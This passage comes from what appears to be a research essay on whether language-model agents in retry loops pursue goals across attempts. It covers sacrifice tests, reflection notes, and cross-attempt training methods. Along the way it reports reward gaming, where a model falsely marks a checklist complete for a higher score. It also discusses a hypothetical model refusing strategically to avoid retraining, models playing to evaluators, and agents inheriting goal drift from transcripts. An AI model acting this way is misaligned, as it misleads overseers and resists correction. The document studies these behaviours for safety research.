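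Evidence from inside the network is similar. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) found that a simple classifier using the activity in one layer of Qwen3-4B could tell short-term from long-term answers with 99.2% accuracy. They also offered the model a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years, with a deadline of one to five years. Only the smaller sum could arrive before the deadline, but the model chose the larger one about half the time. Several frontier models almost never made this mistake.

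Rios-Sialer and colleagues could also shift the model's preference by adding a signal to its internal activity, which is better evidence that the representation affects choices. The shift was largest a few layers before the one where the classifier worked best. So a classifier that finds "the next attempt" in a network would not show whether the model was trying to make that attempt succeed. The timing of the measurement also matters. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a model finding its way through a grid encoded longer plans before it reasoned and mostly its next move afterward.

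### The sacrifice test

The definition of a cross-attempt goal suggests a direct test, which is to offer the actor a worse chance now in return for better chances later. Say the actor must choose between two actions:

- The safe action succeeds with probability 0.6 in every attempt.
- The probing action succeeds with probability 0.3 in this attempt and makes every later attempt certain to succeed.

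The loop scores every attempt, and the actor knows all of this. With one later attempt, probing is worth 0.3 + *g* and playing safe twice is worth 0.6 + 0.6*g*. Probing pays when

$$0.3 + g > 0.6 + 0.6g, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad g > 0.75$$

With two later attempts, the condition is

$$0.3 + g + g^2 > 0.6\,(1 + g + g^2), \quad\text{or}\quad g + g^2 > 0.75$$

which holds when *g* exceeds 0.5. More attempts lower the threshold further, though never below about 0.43.

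| Later attempts | Expected successes, always safe | Expected successes, probing first | Probing pays when *g* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | never |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 0.45 |

A myopic actor compares only 0.6 with 0.3, so it never probes, however many attempts follow. But an actor that declines to probe isn't necessarily myopic. An actor with *g* = 0.6, for example, would play safe with one later attempt and probe with two. Varying the number of later attempts therefore gives a rough estimate of *g*, if the actor believes the numbers and chooses by expected value.

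The result also depends on how the loop scores attempts. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes between scoring the total over all attempts and allowing some free attempts before the one that counts. If the first attempt is free, using it to probe doesn't lower the score. In a loop like Reflexion's, which stops at the first pass, two safe attempts produce at least one pass 84% of the time, while probing first guarantees a pass by the second attempt. An actor that wants the task done by the end of the trial would therefore probe, even if it placed no value on a second success.

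Krueger and colleagues built a similar choice into a game that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's score by half a point in this round and raises it by one point in the next, so the agent gains overall by cooperating when *g* exceeds 0.5.

### Probing for other reasons

An actor might probe out of curiosity or habit. To test for this, researchers can offer the same choice when no later attempt will follow. Psychologists do this with the Horizon Task, which *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) describes. People choose between two slot machines with unknown average payouts. They first make some instructed choices, then get either one free choice or six. The instructed choices give them the same information in both conditions. What they learn from the first free choice is useful only if they have five more. Researchers compare that first choice across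 the two conditions to measure how much the prospect of later choices changed behavior. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) gave the task to a language model, and *CogBench* (2024) included it in a set of psychological tests for such models.

In the wholesaler simulation, a test without this control would have been misleading. Claude Fable 5.1 increased the share of orders it protected by 13 percentage points between day 14 and day 88 in quarters where short deliveries drove customers away, but by 26 points in matched quarters where short deliveries had no such effect. Without the second figure, the first could have been mistaken for concern about losing customers. None of the nine models showed a clearly larger increase when customers could leave. Bansal and colleagues note that two models were already protecting nearly everything by day 14, so the comparison could have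 missed anything those models learned earlier.

Exploration can come even from training that gives later episodes no weight. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) trained a language model to choose among three slot machines whose odds stayed the same for a while. When later episodes had zero weight, the model still tried different machines early on and explored less as evidence came in. It scored about as well as it did when later episodes counted. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the model's payout estimates vary as if drawn at random from the plausible values. If so, an unfamiliar machine would sometimes look like the best choice for the current episode, and a greedy agent would try it.

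If this explanation is right, there should be as much exploration in the last episode as in an earlier one with the same evidence, and the control would detect that. The explanation also wouldn't apply to the two-action test above, because the actor there knows the odds. The weight on later episodes did matter in a harder task, moving across a grid of ice and holes. Without it, the score fell from 0.67 to 0.41, on a scale where random movement gets 0 and perfect play gets 1.

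A language model can also give a patient answer because it is imitating a patient person. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses one prompt telling a model to answer as someone who prefers immediate rewards and another telling it to answer as someone who values long-term gains. Even without such an instruction, a test's wording could evoke either character. Using unfamiliar tasks, giving the actions neutral names, and checking that the result holds across many prompts should help.

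### How the prompt communicates the goal

The hardest problem may be telling the model what to aim for. Krueger and colleagues designed their game to compare learning algorithms, which get their goal from the reward, but a language model with fixed weights has to get its goal from the prompt. If the prompt tells the actor to maximize its total over all attempts, the actor might probe to help later attempts only because the experimenter gave it that goal. If the prompt asks only for success in this attempt, an obedient actor plays safe whatever else it cares about. If the prompt just says to "do well", the model has to guess what the experimenter meant.

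*Coopshift* (2026) gave models the same records of past play and asked for one decision. One prompt added that another round would follow with 99% probability, that later rounds would reveal the action, and that the goal was to maximize long-run points. These instructions made models more cooperative when they shared a common resource. The same instructions lowered claims in the traveler's dilemma, where high claims are the cooperative choice, and had little effect on average in a public goods game. Because the prompt introduced the prospect of another round and the long-run goal together, we can't separate their effects.

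Prompts that ask for exploration raise the same problem. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) used some prompts with an instruction to explore and others that left models to infer that exploring would help. Without the instruction, models often settled early on a poor option. An experimenter who used only the explicit prompts could easily mistake a model's compliance with the instruction for foresight.

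One alternative is to train the model on the game with reward for the current round only, and see whether it still sacrifices. A sacrifice would be harder to attribute to the prompt and therefore more worrying. But given Rentschler and Roberts' result, the control condition with no later attempts would still be needed.

### Playing safe despite a cross-attempt goal

A refusal to probe can come from poor judgment. According to *When Greedy Wins* (2025), language models tend to exploit what has already worked and explore too little, and reinforcement learning can strengthen this tendency. Models trained to imitate a good exploration strategy sometimes gave up on an option too soon after a few bad results. Researchers could ask the actor separately which action gives more successes over the whole trial. If it answers incorrectly, its refusal to probe is weak evidence about its goals.

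A refusal can also be strategic. Carlsmith considers a model that wants unlimited gold coins. The model is offered a chance to give up coins now for more later, and is trained against that choice if it accepts. This should work before the model understands that it is in training. Afterward, the model might refuse because it cares about the long term and accepting would lead to updates that remove its goal. Its answer would then match a myopic model's. In a loop with frozen weights no update follows, but the model may not know that. A model that recognizes the test might also accept or refuse based on what it thinks the evaluators want.

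Asking the model what it wants is no substitute for observing what it acts to obtain. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a consistent gap between the two across a range of recent models, comparing the preferences it measured with what the models would act to obtain. The study did not include the latest frontier models.

### What recent experiments have tested

Most of the recent tests of patience take place within one episode. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent can take 1 point at any of 20 steps, which ends the episode, or wait until the end and get 2. A companion benchmark uses the same rewards. Waiting maximizes reward for the current episode, so even an actor that is myopic in the sense used here would wait. The agent answers with "I wait" or "I eat the marshmallow", which recalls a famous psychology experiment on children,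 so imitation is also hard to rule out.

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) comes closer to testing whether models care about later runs by default. In 18 runs without an assigned task, no agent tried to persist beyond its session. However, the agents could do little except observe and communicate, and they were never given a choice between a benefit in the current session and one in the next.

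The wholesaler simulation has a notebook, matched conditions and real delayed costs, but it grades the 90 days as a whole, so those costs all fall within a single attempt. The models that Jiang and colleagues trained had losses in the first attempt and gains in later ones, but training had rewarded the later results. None of these experiments both offers a model with frozen weights a known loss in one attempt for a gain in the next and includes a control with no next attempt. The two-action test could do both inside an ordinary retry loop. The experimenter would state the odds, vary the number of later attempts from zero to three and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. A myopic actor should probe at the same rate in all four versions.

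## The model that writes the reflection when no weights change

Unlike an actor, the reflection writer can't give up success in the current attempt to improve a later one, because the attempt is over and the loop has recorded the score before the writer starts. Its note can affect only what comes afterward, so if it chooses its words for the sake of any result in the task, that result lies in a later attempt.

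A goal that reaches past the current attempt is therefore much less remarkable in the reflection writer than in the actor. The reflection writer gives up nothing by planning for the next attempt, so such planning is weak evidence of patience. The sacrifice test is possible only when at least two attempts remain, because only then can the note help one attempt while hurting another.

The argument also assumes that the model writing the reflection cares about results at all. A model that writes the reflection only because it was prompted to would be myopic even if every sentence was about the future.

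The asymmetry is weaker in some designs, where notes can help with the current attempt as well as later ones. In *Positive Experience Reflection for Agents in Interactive Text Environments* (Lippmann, Spaan and Yang, 2024), the model also reflects during the attempt, each time it completes part of the task, and the actor can use those reflections immediately. In *EconEvals* (2025), a set of economic tasks for language models, an agent gets 100 attempts at buying equipment on a budget and writes its notes before it submits each plan.

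### Four aims a reflection writer could have

A reflection writer that does care about something could be aiming at any of the following:

- an accurate diagnosis of the failure, for its own sake;
- success in the next attempt;
- success over the rest of the trial;
- something beyond the trial.

One note would usually serve all four, but after a small change to the room-booking task, it no longer does. Suppose the loop runs three attempts whatever the results, and memory holds a single sentence, which the model writes after the first attempt. The actor failed because it booked Birch, which seats six, for a team of eight. The transcript available to the reflection writer shows that Cedar seats ten. The writer also has the information that the third attempt will use the following week's calendar, when Cedar is closed for repairs. As before, the actor can open only eight pages per attempt. The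 success rates below are invented.

| Aim | Note | Second attempt | Third attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate diagnosis | "I booked Birch without noticing that it seats only six." | 60% | 60% |
| Next attempt | "Book Cedar." | 95% | 10% |
| Rest of the trial | "Open the room pages one by one and book the first room that seats eight." | 80% | 80% |
| Beyond the trial | "Booking systems often hide size limits, so look for one before you commit." | 70% | 70% |

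"Book Cedar" is the best note for the second attempt and the worst for the third, when the actor would waste its pages on a closed room. Searching page by page sometimes runs into the page limit, but it works equally well in both weeks. If *g* is the weight the reflection writer gives the third attempt relative to the second, it should prefer the search when

$$0.8 + 0.8g > 0.95 + 0.1g, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad g > 0.21$$

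The one-sentence limit is essential because, with more space, the reflection writer could recommend Cedar for the second attempt and a search for the third, and nobody could tell from the note how much weight it gave each attempt.

The general advice about booking systems would make sense if the company planned to keep the note and show it to agents that book trains or hotels. A model might want those runs to go well too, or it might want something else, such as for the company to fix its search page. Separately, a loop that keeps notes by their scores can favor notes that are useful beyond the current attempt, regardless of what the model writing them wanted.

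It is hard to infer a model's aim from its note about a failure, because an accurate diagnosis often helps the next attempt. In *Illusions of reflection*, eight models wrote trick questions for a psychology test, reflected on the ones that broke the rules, and tried again. They did best when the retry prompt included their explanation of the failure. Their step-by-step instructions and keywords worked no better than a plain retry. Explanations added about one valid question, and the advantage wasn't statistically significant within most of the models. Still, a model that aimed only to succeed on the next attempt might reasonably write a pure diagnosis, so we can tell from a note whether the model was aiming for accuracy or for success only when the two aims conflict.

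An accurate diagnosis and a higher score conflict in the checklist task that McKee-Reid and colleagues used. The model received a reward of −1 for truthfully reporting that the checklist was incomplete and 1 for claiming that everything was done. An accurate diagnosis would say that the report was correct and the scoring was bad. When the model planned to mark the list as complete, it was evidently seeking a higher score in the next attempt. In other runs, it tried to do the missing work, although the task prompt made clear that it was too late. It was also looking ahead to the next attempt in those runs, but with a different idea of success.

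### Where such an aim could come from

The simplest source is the instruction. The model is typically told to write a plan, and in some prompts it is also told that the agent will read the note before trying again. For the question-answering tasks, Shinn and colleagues also put two example reflections in the prompt, so the model had a pattern to copy. Before their models wrote any reflection, McKee-Reid and colleagues told them in a system prompt that they were in reinforcement learning, that scores ran from roughly −5 to 15, and that files would persist across episodes.

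Changing the instruction can change what the notes are for. After each success, Lippmann and colleagues prompted the model to work out why its approach had worked and what would generalize. With GPT-4o, their loop averaged 54.6 out of 100 on a set of simulated science experiments, compared with 45.3 for Reflexion. When they limited the loop to reflecting on failures, the score fell to 44.9. Most of the gain apparently came from asking for notes on successes, and a model could write notes on either successes or failures without caring about later attempts.

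A model can also learn to write reflections on failure by imitation, because ordinary text is full of people explaining what went wrong and what they will do next time. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected such explanations directly in *TEC*. They had 46 people answer 58 difficult questions by searching the web. Participants could try as many times as they needed, or give up after five failures. After each wrong answer, they had to watch a replay of their own browsing and fill in a form with a diagnosis and a plan before trying again.

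The 2,946 reflections people wrote were fairly specific. For example, when people blamed the format of their answer, they planned to correct it 57% of the time. A model trained on these reflections would learn to follow a diagnosis with a plan for the next try. But the form required a plan, so even these human reflections are poor evidence of how far ahead people look without prompting.

A model can write what looks like a reflection without doing better on the next try. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-8B the same questions as people, and prompted the models to reflect after each error. The better model matched people on the first try, but people improved significantly over later tries and the models didn't. The models mostly reworded their searches, while people changed strategy. Both models are small and dated, so newer ones may well do better.

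In *Illusions of reflection*, OpenAI's o4-mini had to find a trick question that wasn't already in the psychology test. It chose a well-known riddle about lily pads, reasoning incorrectly that the test didn't include it. After reflecting, it chose the same riddle again and gave the same justification. Across all eight models, faults recurred at a rate of 85%, compared with the 75% expected from random draws from the same mix of faults. The paper concludes that the reflections lack the goal-driven monitoring that people use to catch their mistakes. That reading is reasonable, but the behavior could also come from a model that has the goal of succeeding on the next try and is bad at finding its own errors.

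Earlier training can also leave habits that carry over into the loop. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) put agents into three text environments for 100 steps with no task and measured how much they discovered. It found that reinforcement learning on tasks can make models worse at exploring. In *EconEvals*, newer reasoning models tried a larger share of distinct purchase plans than older ones when all were urged to explore thoroughly. This difference had no clear relationship with their scores, so it looks more like a tendency than a skill. Models that write reflections could plausibly differ in a similar way in how far ahead they plan, but neither paper measured that.

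### Is a goal from the prompt the model's own goal?

If the policy is the weights together with the text in view, then an aim that comes from the prompt belongs to the policy. Whether it also belongs to the model in some more lasting sense depends on what happens when the text changes. Three changes to the reflection prompt would help to find out:

- **Remove the aim.** Show the model the failed transcript and ask for comments, without mentioning a retry.
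- **Rule out a retry.** Add that the loop has ended and that nobody will run the task again.
- **Reverse the aim.** Ask for a note that will make the next attempt fail, in a setting where failure does no harm.

If the model stops planning ahead when the instruction is removed, the instruction was probably the source. If it keeps writing "in the next attempt I will" after being told there won't be one, it is probably imitating the usual form of a reflection or following a habit, since the note can't improve any later result. The best evidence that the model has a goal of its own would be that it writes notes that help a possible next attempt without being asked to, and stops when no attempt will follow. If instructed to make the next attempt worse, such a model might also write a less harmful note than it could have.

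Even if the model showed that pattern, its aim could still come indirectly from the prompt. Someone who shows a model a failed attempt usually wants the task to succeed eventually, so a model trained to be helpful could infer that aim from a bare request for comments. The model might also not believe that the loop has ended.

The distinction may not matter much for predicting what happens inside one loop, because the code pastes in the same reflection prompt after every failure, so an aim that depends on the prompt is there every time. It matters when someone edits the prompt, moves the notes into another system or swaps in a different model, because such an aim should then change too.

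### Telling the actor about the next attempt

The actor that booked Birch had no information that a retry would follow, but from the second attempt on, it could have inferred from the notes that it was in a series. Whether this changes an actor's behavior is a question about the actor's own horizon. Researchers could test it by changing only whether the actor is told that a retry will follow. *Random Exploration is Random* describes the Horizon Task, which is a good model for such a test.

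*EconEvals* includes a similar experiment. It reran the equipment task with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which explored less than the other non-reasoning models at the time. One version of the prompt added the total number of attempts. Another also explained that only the best plan would count, so failed experiments would not lower the score. The table gives the share of purchase plans that were distinct at three levels of difficulty.

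| Prompt | Basic | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts not given | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| 100 attempts | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| 100 attempts, only the best counts | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.52 |

Exploration rose on the hard problems and fell on the medium ones. Scores fell slightly, but the drop was not statistically significant. A model that planned across attempts should have explored more once it knew that only the best attempt counted. However, the original prompt already mentioned previous attempts and urged the model to explore, so the experiment tested the effect of knowing how many attempts there would be, not that there would be more than one. Gemini 1.5 Pro is also several generations old.

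Newer models may respond more. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) gave people and models repeated choices between options with unknown payouts. Models explored more than people at the beginning and less toward the end. Letting the models think before choosing increased directed exploration, which means choosing an option because little is known about it. When the payouts changed over time, even the thinking models did almost no directed exploration. A planner would explore early, but so would a model that simply became more certain as it went along.

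In a loop that stops at the first pass, an actor told it can try again may also become careless, which would lower its score without helping later attempts. A drop in first-attempt success would therefore not be enough to show planning. Researchers would also need to check whether the actor collected information it had no use for yet, such as the sizes of rooms it wasn't going to book.

### Inherited goal drift

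A model can also pick up a goal from the record of earlier work, even when its instructions conflict with that goal. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inherited Goal Drift* by having one model take over a task from another. They use "goal drift" to mean behavior that moves away from the goal in the system prompt.

In their main setting, an agent manages a hedge fund's portfolio and trades once a quarter. Its system prompt gives it a single goal, either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. The stocks are chosen so that it can't do both. Meanwhile, emails and news reports press it toward the other goal, and if it gives in, it receives messages praising the change. The drift score is

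$$D = 0.5 - 0.5\,\frac{B_{\text{goal}} - B_{\text{other}}}{B_{\text{total}}}$$

where the *B*s are the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal, the money in stocks that serve the other one, and the total budget. If the agent has invested everything, *D* is just the share in the wrong stocks. A portfolio split 70 to 30 in favor of the assigned goal scores 0.3. The score depends only on the current portfolio, so an agent can return to zero by selling what it shouldn't hold.

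Menon and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-235B in one configuration each, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both with and without a thinking mode, for a total of eight configurations. Each trading experiment used ten random seeds. In the takeover experiments, GPT-4o-mini did the first part of the task, and a newer model continued from the full transcript for ten more steps.

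| What the model starts from | Which models reliably pursued the assigned goal |
|---|---|
| Nothing; it trades for 30 steps under pressure | all except GPT-4o-mini |
| 30 steps in which GPT-4o-mini drifted | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini |
| GPT-4o-mini's run with a 16-step temporary goal | GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking |
| GPT-4o-mini's run with a 32-step temporary goal | GPT-5.1 |
| 15 steps of its own work toward the opposite goal | GPT and Gemini models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking |

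The main result, in the first two rows, is that models that had resisted 30 steps of pressure often gave in when they were given a transcript from a model that hadn't. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking generally drifted further after they took over. In one run, Qwen wrote about "reinforcing our commitment to sustainability and renewable energy", although its goal was profit. Results varied a lot between runs, and all these takeovers started from the same GPT-4o-mini run, so the exact ranking of the models may not hold for other transcripts.

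In the runs with a temporary goal, the system prompt told the agent to cut emissions until the fund reached a target and then switch to profit. The newer model took control ten steps after the agent should have switched. Most models identified profit as the current goal and put new money into the right stocks, but they kept the old low-emission stocks. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt explicitly covered existing investments. It is weaker evidence of an inherited aim, though, because a model could keep the old stocks out of caution or inertia while otherwise pursuing the right goal.

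The last row comes from an experiment that reverses the prompt. After a model had worked toward profit for 15 steps, the researchers rewrote the original system prompt, without announcing the change, so that the goal was to minimize emissions. A run counted as a switch if the average drift from the profit goal was above 0.8 over the next ten steps. Qwen and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking consistently kept pursuing profit. With thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched, and in one run it wrote, "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!" So some models kept pursuing a goal after it was removed from the prompt, because the transcript still contained many examples of acting on it.

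The researchers ran two more tests to look for an explanation. Making the system prompt more explicit about existing investments helped GPT-5-mini a lot but made little difference to most of the others. The researchers also put a contradictory goal in the first user message to see which models would prioritize the system prompt. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 followed the system prompt in every run, and Qwen came next, even though it had been among the most prone to drift. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually followed the user, but it had switched reliably when the system prompt changed. Obedience to the system prompt therefore doesn't explain the results well.

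When a model continues its predecessor's trades, copying may explain more than a shared goal does. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues, who built the trading simulation, filled the context with examples of the agent giving meaningless replies to messages. The more examples there were, the more the agent drifted afterward. They attribute the drift to matching the pattern in the context rather than to the amount of text since the goal was stated.

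The effect was also weaker in a second setting, where the agent ordered patients in an emergency room. Its assigned goal was to put insured patients first, and the pressure was to put the sickest first. Drift was the share of patient pairs in the wrong order. Only Qwen still drifted noticeably after taking over from a GPT-4o-mini run under pressure, and only Qwen and Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to recover completely after a run with a temporary goal. Each experiment used five seeds. Menon and colleagues think the simpler choices may have made the goal easier to follow, but the runs also differed in length, and the models may have had their own views about which patients should come first.

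### From transcripts to reflections

None of these experiments involved a reflection or a new attempt. The new model continued the same simulation with the same portfolio, so by the definitions used here the takeover happened in the middle of one attempt. In a retry loop, the environment resets, so the actor doesn't inherit a portfolio of the wrong stocks. The pressure also continued after the takeover, so some of the later drift could have come from new emails rather than the transcript.

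A reflection is a few sentences under its own heading, while Menon and colleagues' models saw a long record that looked like their own past actions. If drift comes from copying many examples, a short note should pass on a goal less strongly. But a note is also direct advice to the actor, and a clear sentence such as "we should put sustainability first" might have more influence than 30 steps of trading. The drift experiments can't show which effect is larger. Researchers could test this by having a model write a reflection on GPT-4o-mini's drifted run and then starting new runs from an empty portfolio, some with only the reflection, some with only the transcript and some with neither.

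The inherited aims were also about which stocks to buy, and no model accepted a worse result in one attempt to improve another. A closer test would start with a note advising the actor to use its next attempt to look up room sizes, even though that attempt would fail. If the actor followed the advice, it would have adopted a goal from the note that reached past the current attempt, at least while the note stayed in its prompt. The researchers could then delete the note and see whether the next reflection still recommended accepting a failed attempt in order to collect information.

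## Training a model to write reflections that help later attempts

If the weights stay fixed while the loop runs, any concern for the next attempt that the model has when it writes a reflection can come only from its prompt or from earlier training. Developers can also run the loop during training and adjust the weights according to how later attempts turn out. The model then becomes more or less likely to write a given reflection depending on the result of the attempt that followed it.

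*Agent-Reflex* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) teaches models to recover from errors within a single run, so no credit crosses attempts. The most complete method that does carry credit across attempts is LaMer, which Jiang and colleagues used to train Qwen3-4B.

### How LaMer assigns credit

LaMer runs the retry loop for up to three attempts per trial and stops at the first success. The prompt includes the earlier transcripts as well as the reflections. The reward is 10 for a success and 0 for a failure.

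Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the reward that follows it in the same attempt. LaMer adds the rewards of later attempts:

$$G_t^{(n)} = r_t^{(n)} + \gamma\, r^{(n+1)} + \gamma^2 r^{(n+2)} + \dots$$

G is the credit for the action at step *t* of attempt *n*. The first term is the reward still to come in that attempt, and the other terms are the total rewards of the attempts that follow. The discount γ is 0.6 by default. It describes how much the training rewards an actor for the next attempt, whereas the similar weight *g* in the sacrifice test describes how much the actor cares about that attempt.

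Suppose LaMer were training on the room-booking task, where the first two attempts failed and the third passed. Ignoring a smaller discount for delay within an attempt, actions in the third attempt would get a credit of 10, those in the second 6, and those in the first 3.6, even the mistaken booking of Birch.

For each task, LaMer runs a group of eight trials and compares their returns. An action becomes more likely if its credit was above the group's average and less likely if it was below. So booking Birch would become more common only if trials that began that way tended to do better than the others.

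Reflections also get credit, which the paper's main text describes as the reward obtained in the next attempt and the appendix describes as the reward in subsequent attempts. The difference would matter for the first note in the example, about checking the number of seats. Because the second attempt failed, the note would get no reward if only the next attempt counted, but it would get some if the third attempt counted as well.

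### LaMer against single-attempt training

Jiang and colleagues compared LaMer with four methods that train on single attempts. The strongest was GiGPO, which LaMer also uses as its optimizer, so the two differ mainly in the retry loop and the credit from later attempts. The tests included Webshop and two puzzles on six-by-six boards. In MineSweeper, the player must open every safe cell without hitting any of the three hidden mines. In Sokoban, the player pushes two boxes onto targets and can see the whole board. The table gives success rates in percent.

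| Environment | GiGPO, first attempt | GiGPO, within three | LaMer, first attempt | LaMer, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | 73.4 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 89.1 |
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 44.1 | 42.4 | 55.9 |

GiGPO's retries in this table ran without notes. When GiGPO had the same memory as LaMer, its success rate within three attempts was 60.4% on MineSweeper, 74.0% on Webshop and 47.9% on Sokoban. LaMer still led by 8 to 15 points, so access to notes explains only part of the difference.

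It is harder to tell how much of LaMer's improvement comes from learning between attempts. If each MineSweeper attempt had succeeded independently 44.1% of the time, LaMer would have solved 82.5% of boards within three attempts, which is more than it did. Plain retries would do worse because some boards are harder than others, but nobody has measured how much worse. Jiang and colleagues also found that LaMer's attempts at the same task varied more than those of models trained on single attempts, and a model gains more from retries when its attempts vary, even if it ignores its notes.

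The memory experiments suggest that the notes matter. Jiang and colleagues trained versions of LaMer whose memory held only transcripts, only reflections, or both.

| Memory | Sokoban | MineSweeper | Webshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts only | 34.8 | 69.5 | 89.3 |
| Reflections only | 56.4 | 80.5 | 92.8 |
| Both (the default) | 55.9 | 74.4 | 89.1 |

Changing what was in the model's memory made a difference of more than 20 points on Sokoban, which suggests that the model wasn't ignoring it. Reflections alone worked best everywhere, perhaps because they are shorter and more focused. They can still be poor, though. In one printed example, the trained model recommends opening a MineSweeper cell because it isn't next to any opened cell, then says it is next to an opened cell showing a 2.

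LaMer's lead over GiGPO may not be robust. *MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained both methods on the same base model, this time letting it reason at length before acting. LaMer did better than GiGPO at tic-tac-toe (60.2% to 41.4%) and slightly better on AlfWorld, but worse on Sokoban (68.8% to 71.9%) and Webshop (70.3% to 79.7%). Yang and colleagues were testing their own competing method, so they may not have tuned the older ones as well.

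### Why LaMer's first attempts got worse

LaMer's first attempts were 7.9 points worse than GiGPO's on MineSweeper and 5.6 points worse on Webshop. One explanation is that the model was exploring deliberately. Opening a mine ends a MineSweeper attempt, but the mines stay in the same places for the next one, so a losing click still reveals something useful. Webshop also hides information, since the agent has to open a product's page to see its details. Sokoban hides nothing, so a model that explores deliberately would have less reason to sacrifice a first attempt for information, and LaMer's first attempts there were no worse than GiGPO's.

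The experiments with other discounts only partly fit this explanation. A higher discount, around 0.9, worked best for MineSweeper, as expected if early information is valuable there. But 0.6 worked best for Webshop, which also hides information, and for Sokoban.

Another explanation is that LaMer had less practice at starting without notes. To give both methods the same number of attempts, Jiang and colleagues ran 24 separate attempts per task for GiGPO and eight trials of up to three attempts for LaMer. All 24 of GiGPO's attempts were first attempts, compared with eight of LaMer's. This difference should have hurt LaMer on Sokoban too, unless something else in the training made up for it.

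LaMer also weakens the incentive to succeed on the first attempt, because a trial stops after a success but continues after a failure. In single-attempt training, a success earns a reward of 10 and a failure earns nothing. In LaMer, a failed first attempt leaves two more attempts, which have an expected reward of about 2.9 after discounting at the success rates reported for MineSweeper. First attempts could therefore get worse even if the model learned nothing from them.

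On the other hand, the stopping rule makes it less worthwhile to give up a good chance of success for information. Take the sacrifice test's choice between a safe 60% chance and a probing 30% chance that makes later attempts certain. Counting a success as 1, the main plans are worth the following under LaMer's rules:

| Plan | Value at a discount of 0.6 |
|---|---|
| Play safe in every attempt | 0.78 |
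| Play safe first, probe if that fails | 0.77 |
| Probe first | 0.72 |

Even with a higher discount, as long as it is below 1, probing first is worth less than playing safe first and probing after a failure. So LaMer's objective would teach an actor to fail this version of the test. The objective rewards exploration mainly when the first attempt would probably fail anyway, or when getting the information gives up little reward.

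First attempts can also get worse when no information passes between attempts. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) studies training that rewards a model if at least one of *k* independent answers is correct. Other researchers had found that this training can lower the success rate of a single answer. That is puzzling because, for any one question, raising the chance that a single answer is correct also raises the chance that at least one of several is.

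The conflict appears only across questions. If the model answers a question correctly with probability *p*, this training gives the question a weight of

$$k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

relative to ordinary training. With three answers, a question that the model gets right 10% of the time has a weight of 2.43, and one it gets right 90% of the time has a weight of 0.03. The updates therefore go mostly toward the hard questions. All questions share the same network weights, so if what helps on the hard ones hurts on the others, the average success rate of a single answer can fall.

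LaMer's objective would have a milder version of this effect. If its attempts were independent, a discount of 0.6 would give weights of about 1.7 and 0.5 for the same two success rates. This could have lowered first-attempt success on MineSweeper and Webshop even if the model did no exploration, though I see no reason in this argument for Sokoban to be an exception.

When Jiang and colleagues trained a second base model, Llama-3.1-8B, LaMer's first attempts were better than GiGPO's in both puzzles, by 47.7% to 39.1% on MineSweeper and by 17.6% to 5.9% on Sokoban. This doesn't rule out deliberate exploration, because an actor could explore and still do better than a weak baseline. But the drop in first-attempt performance that was supposed to reveal exploration was absent, even in MineSweeper, where the mines are hidden. The case for exploration therefore rests on three environments and one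 small model, and the lack of practice and the stopping rule could explain much of the drop there.

A more direct test would be to look at the clicks. Researchers can calculate from the numbers on a MineSweeper board how likely each unopened cell is to hide a mine and how much information opening it would give. If LaMer's actor passed over a safer cell for a more informative one more often in first attempts than in last attempts, that would be much better evidence than the success rates.

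### Rewarding only the last attempt

Yang and colleagues went further than LaMer and made the last attempt the objective. Their method, MAGE, rewards each attempt for the change in score since the one before. With three attempts, the changes add up to

$$r_1 + (r_2 - r_1) + (r_3 - r_2) = r_3$$

so a success in the first attempt adds nothing to the total, because it makes the second attempt's improvement smaller. Yang and colleagues write that the policy "is not incentivized to maximize rewards in the initial two episodes".

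That isn't quite true of the version they trained, which also uses a discount of 0.6. An action in the second attempt gets credit for

$$(r_2 - r_1) + 0.6\,(r_3 - r_2) = 0.4\,r_2 + 0.6\,r_3 - r_1$$

The first result is already fixed by then, so the action can affect only the current result, weighted at 40%, and the next, weighted at 60%. This weights the next attempt more heavily than the present one, which LaMer never does.

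On Sokoban, MAGE's success rate rose from 40.6% in the first attempt to 77.3%, and on Webshop from 66.4% to 100% by the fifth. Yang and colleagues interpret the Sokoban figures as strategic probing. But everything on a Sokoban board is visible from the start, so the reward may have given the model too little reason to do well early. Their result weakens the inference from LaMer because it suggests that a poor first attempt can result from the reward even when there is little to discover.

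### Which text gets the reward

LaMer trains the actor and the reflection writer together. Other methods reward only some of the text, and the choice of which text to reward determines which role has an incentive to look ahead.

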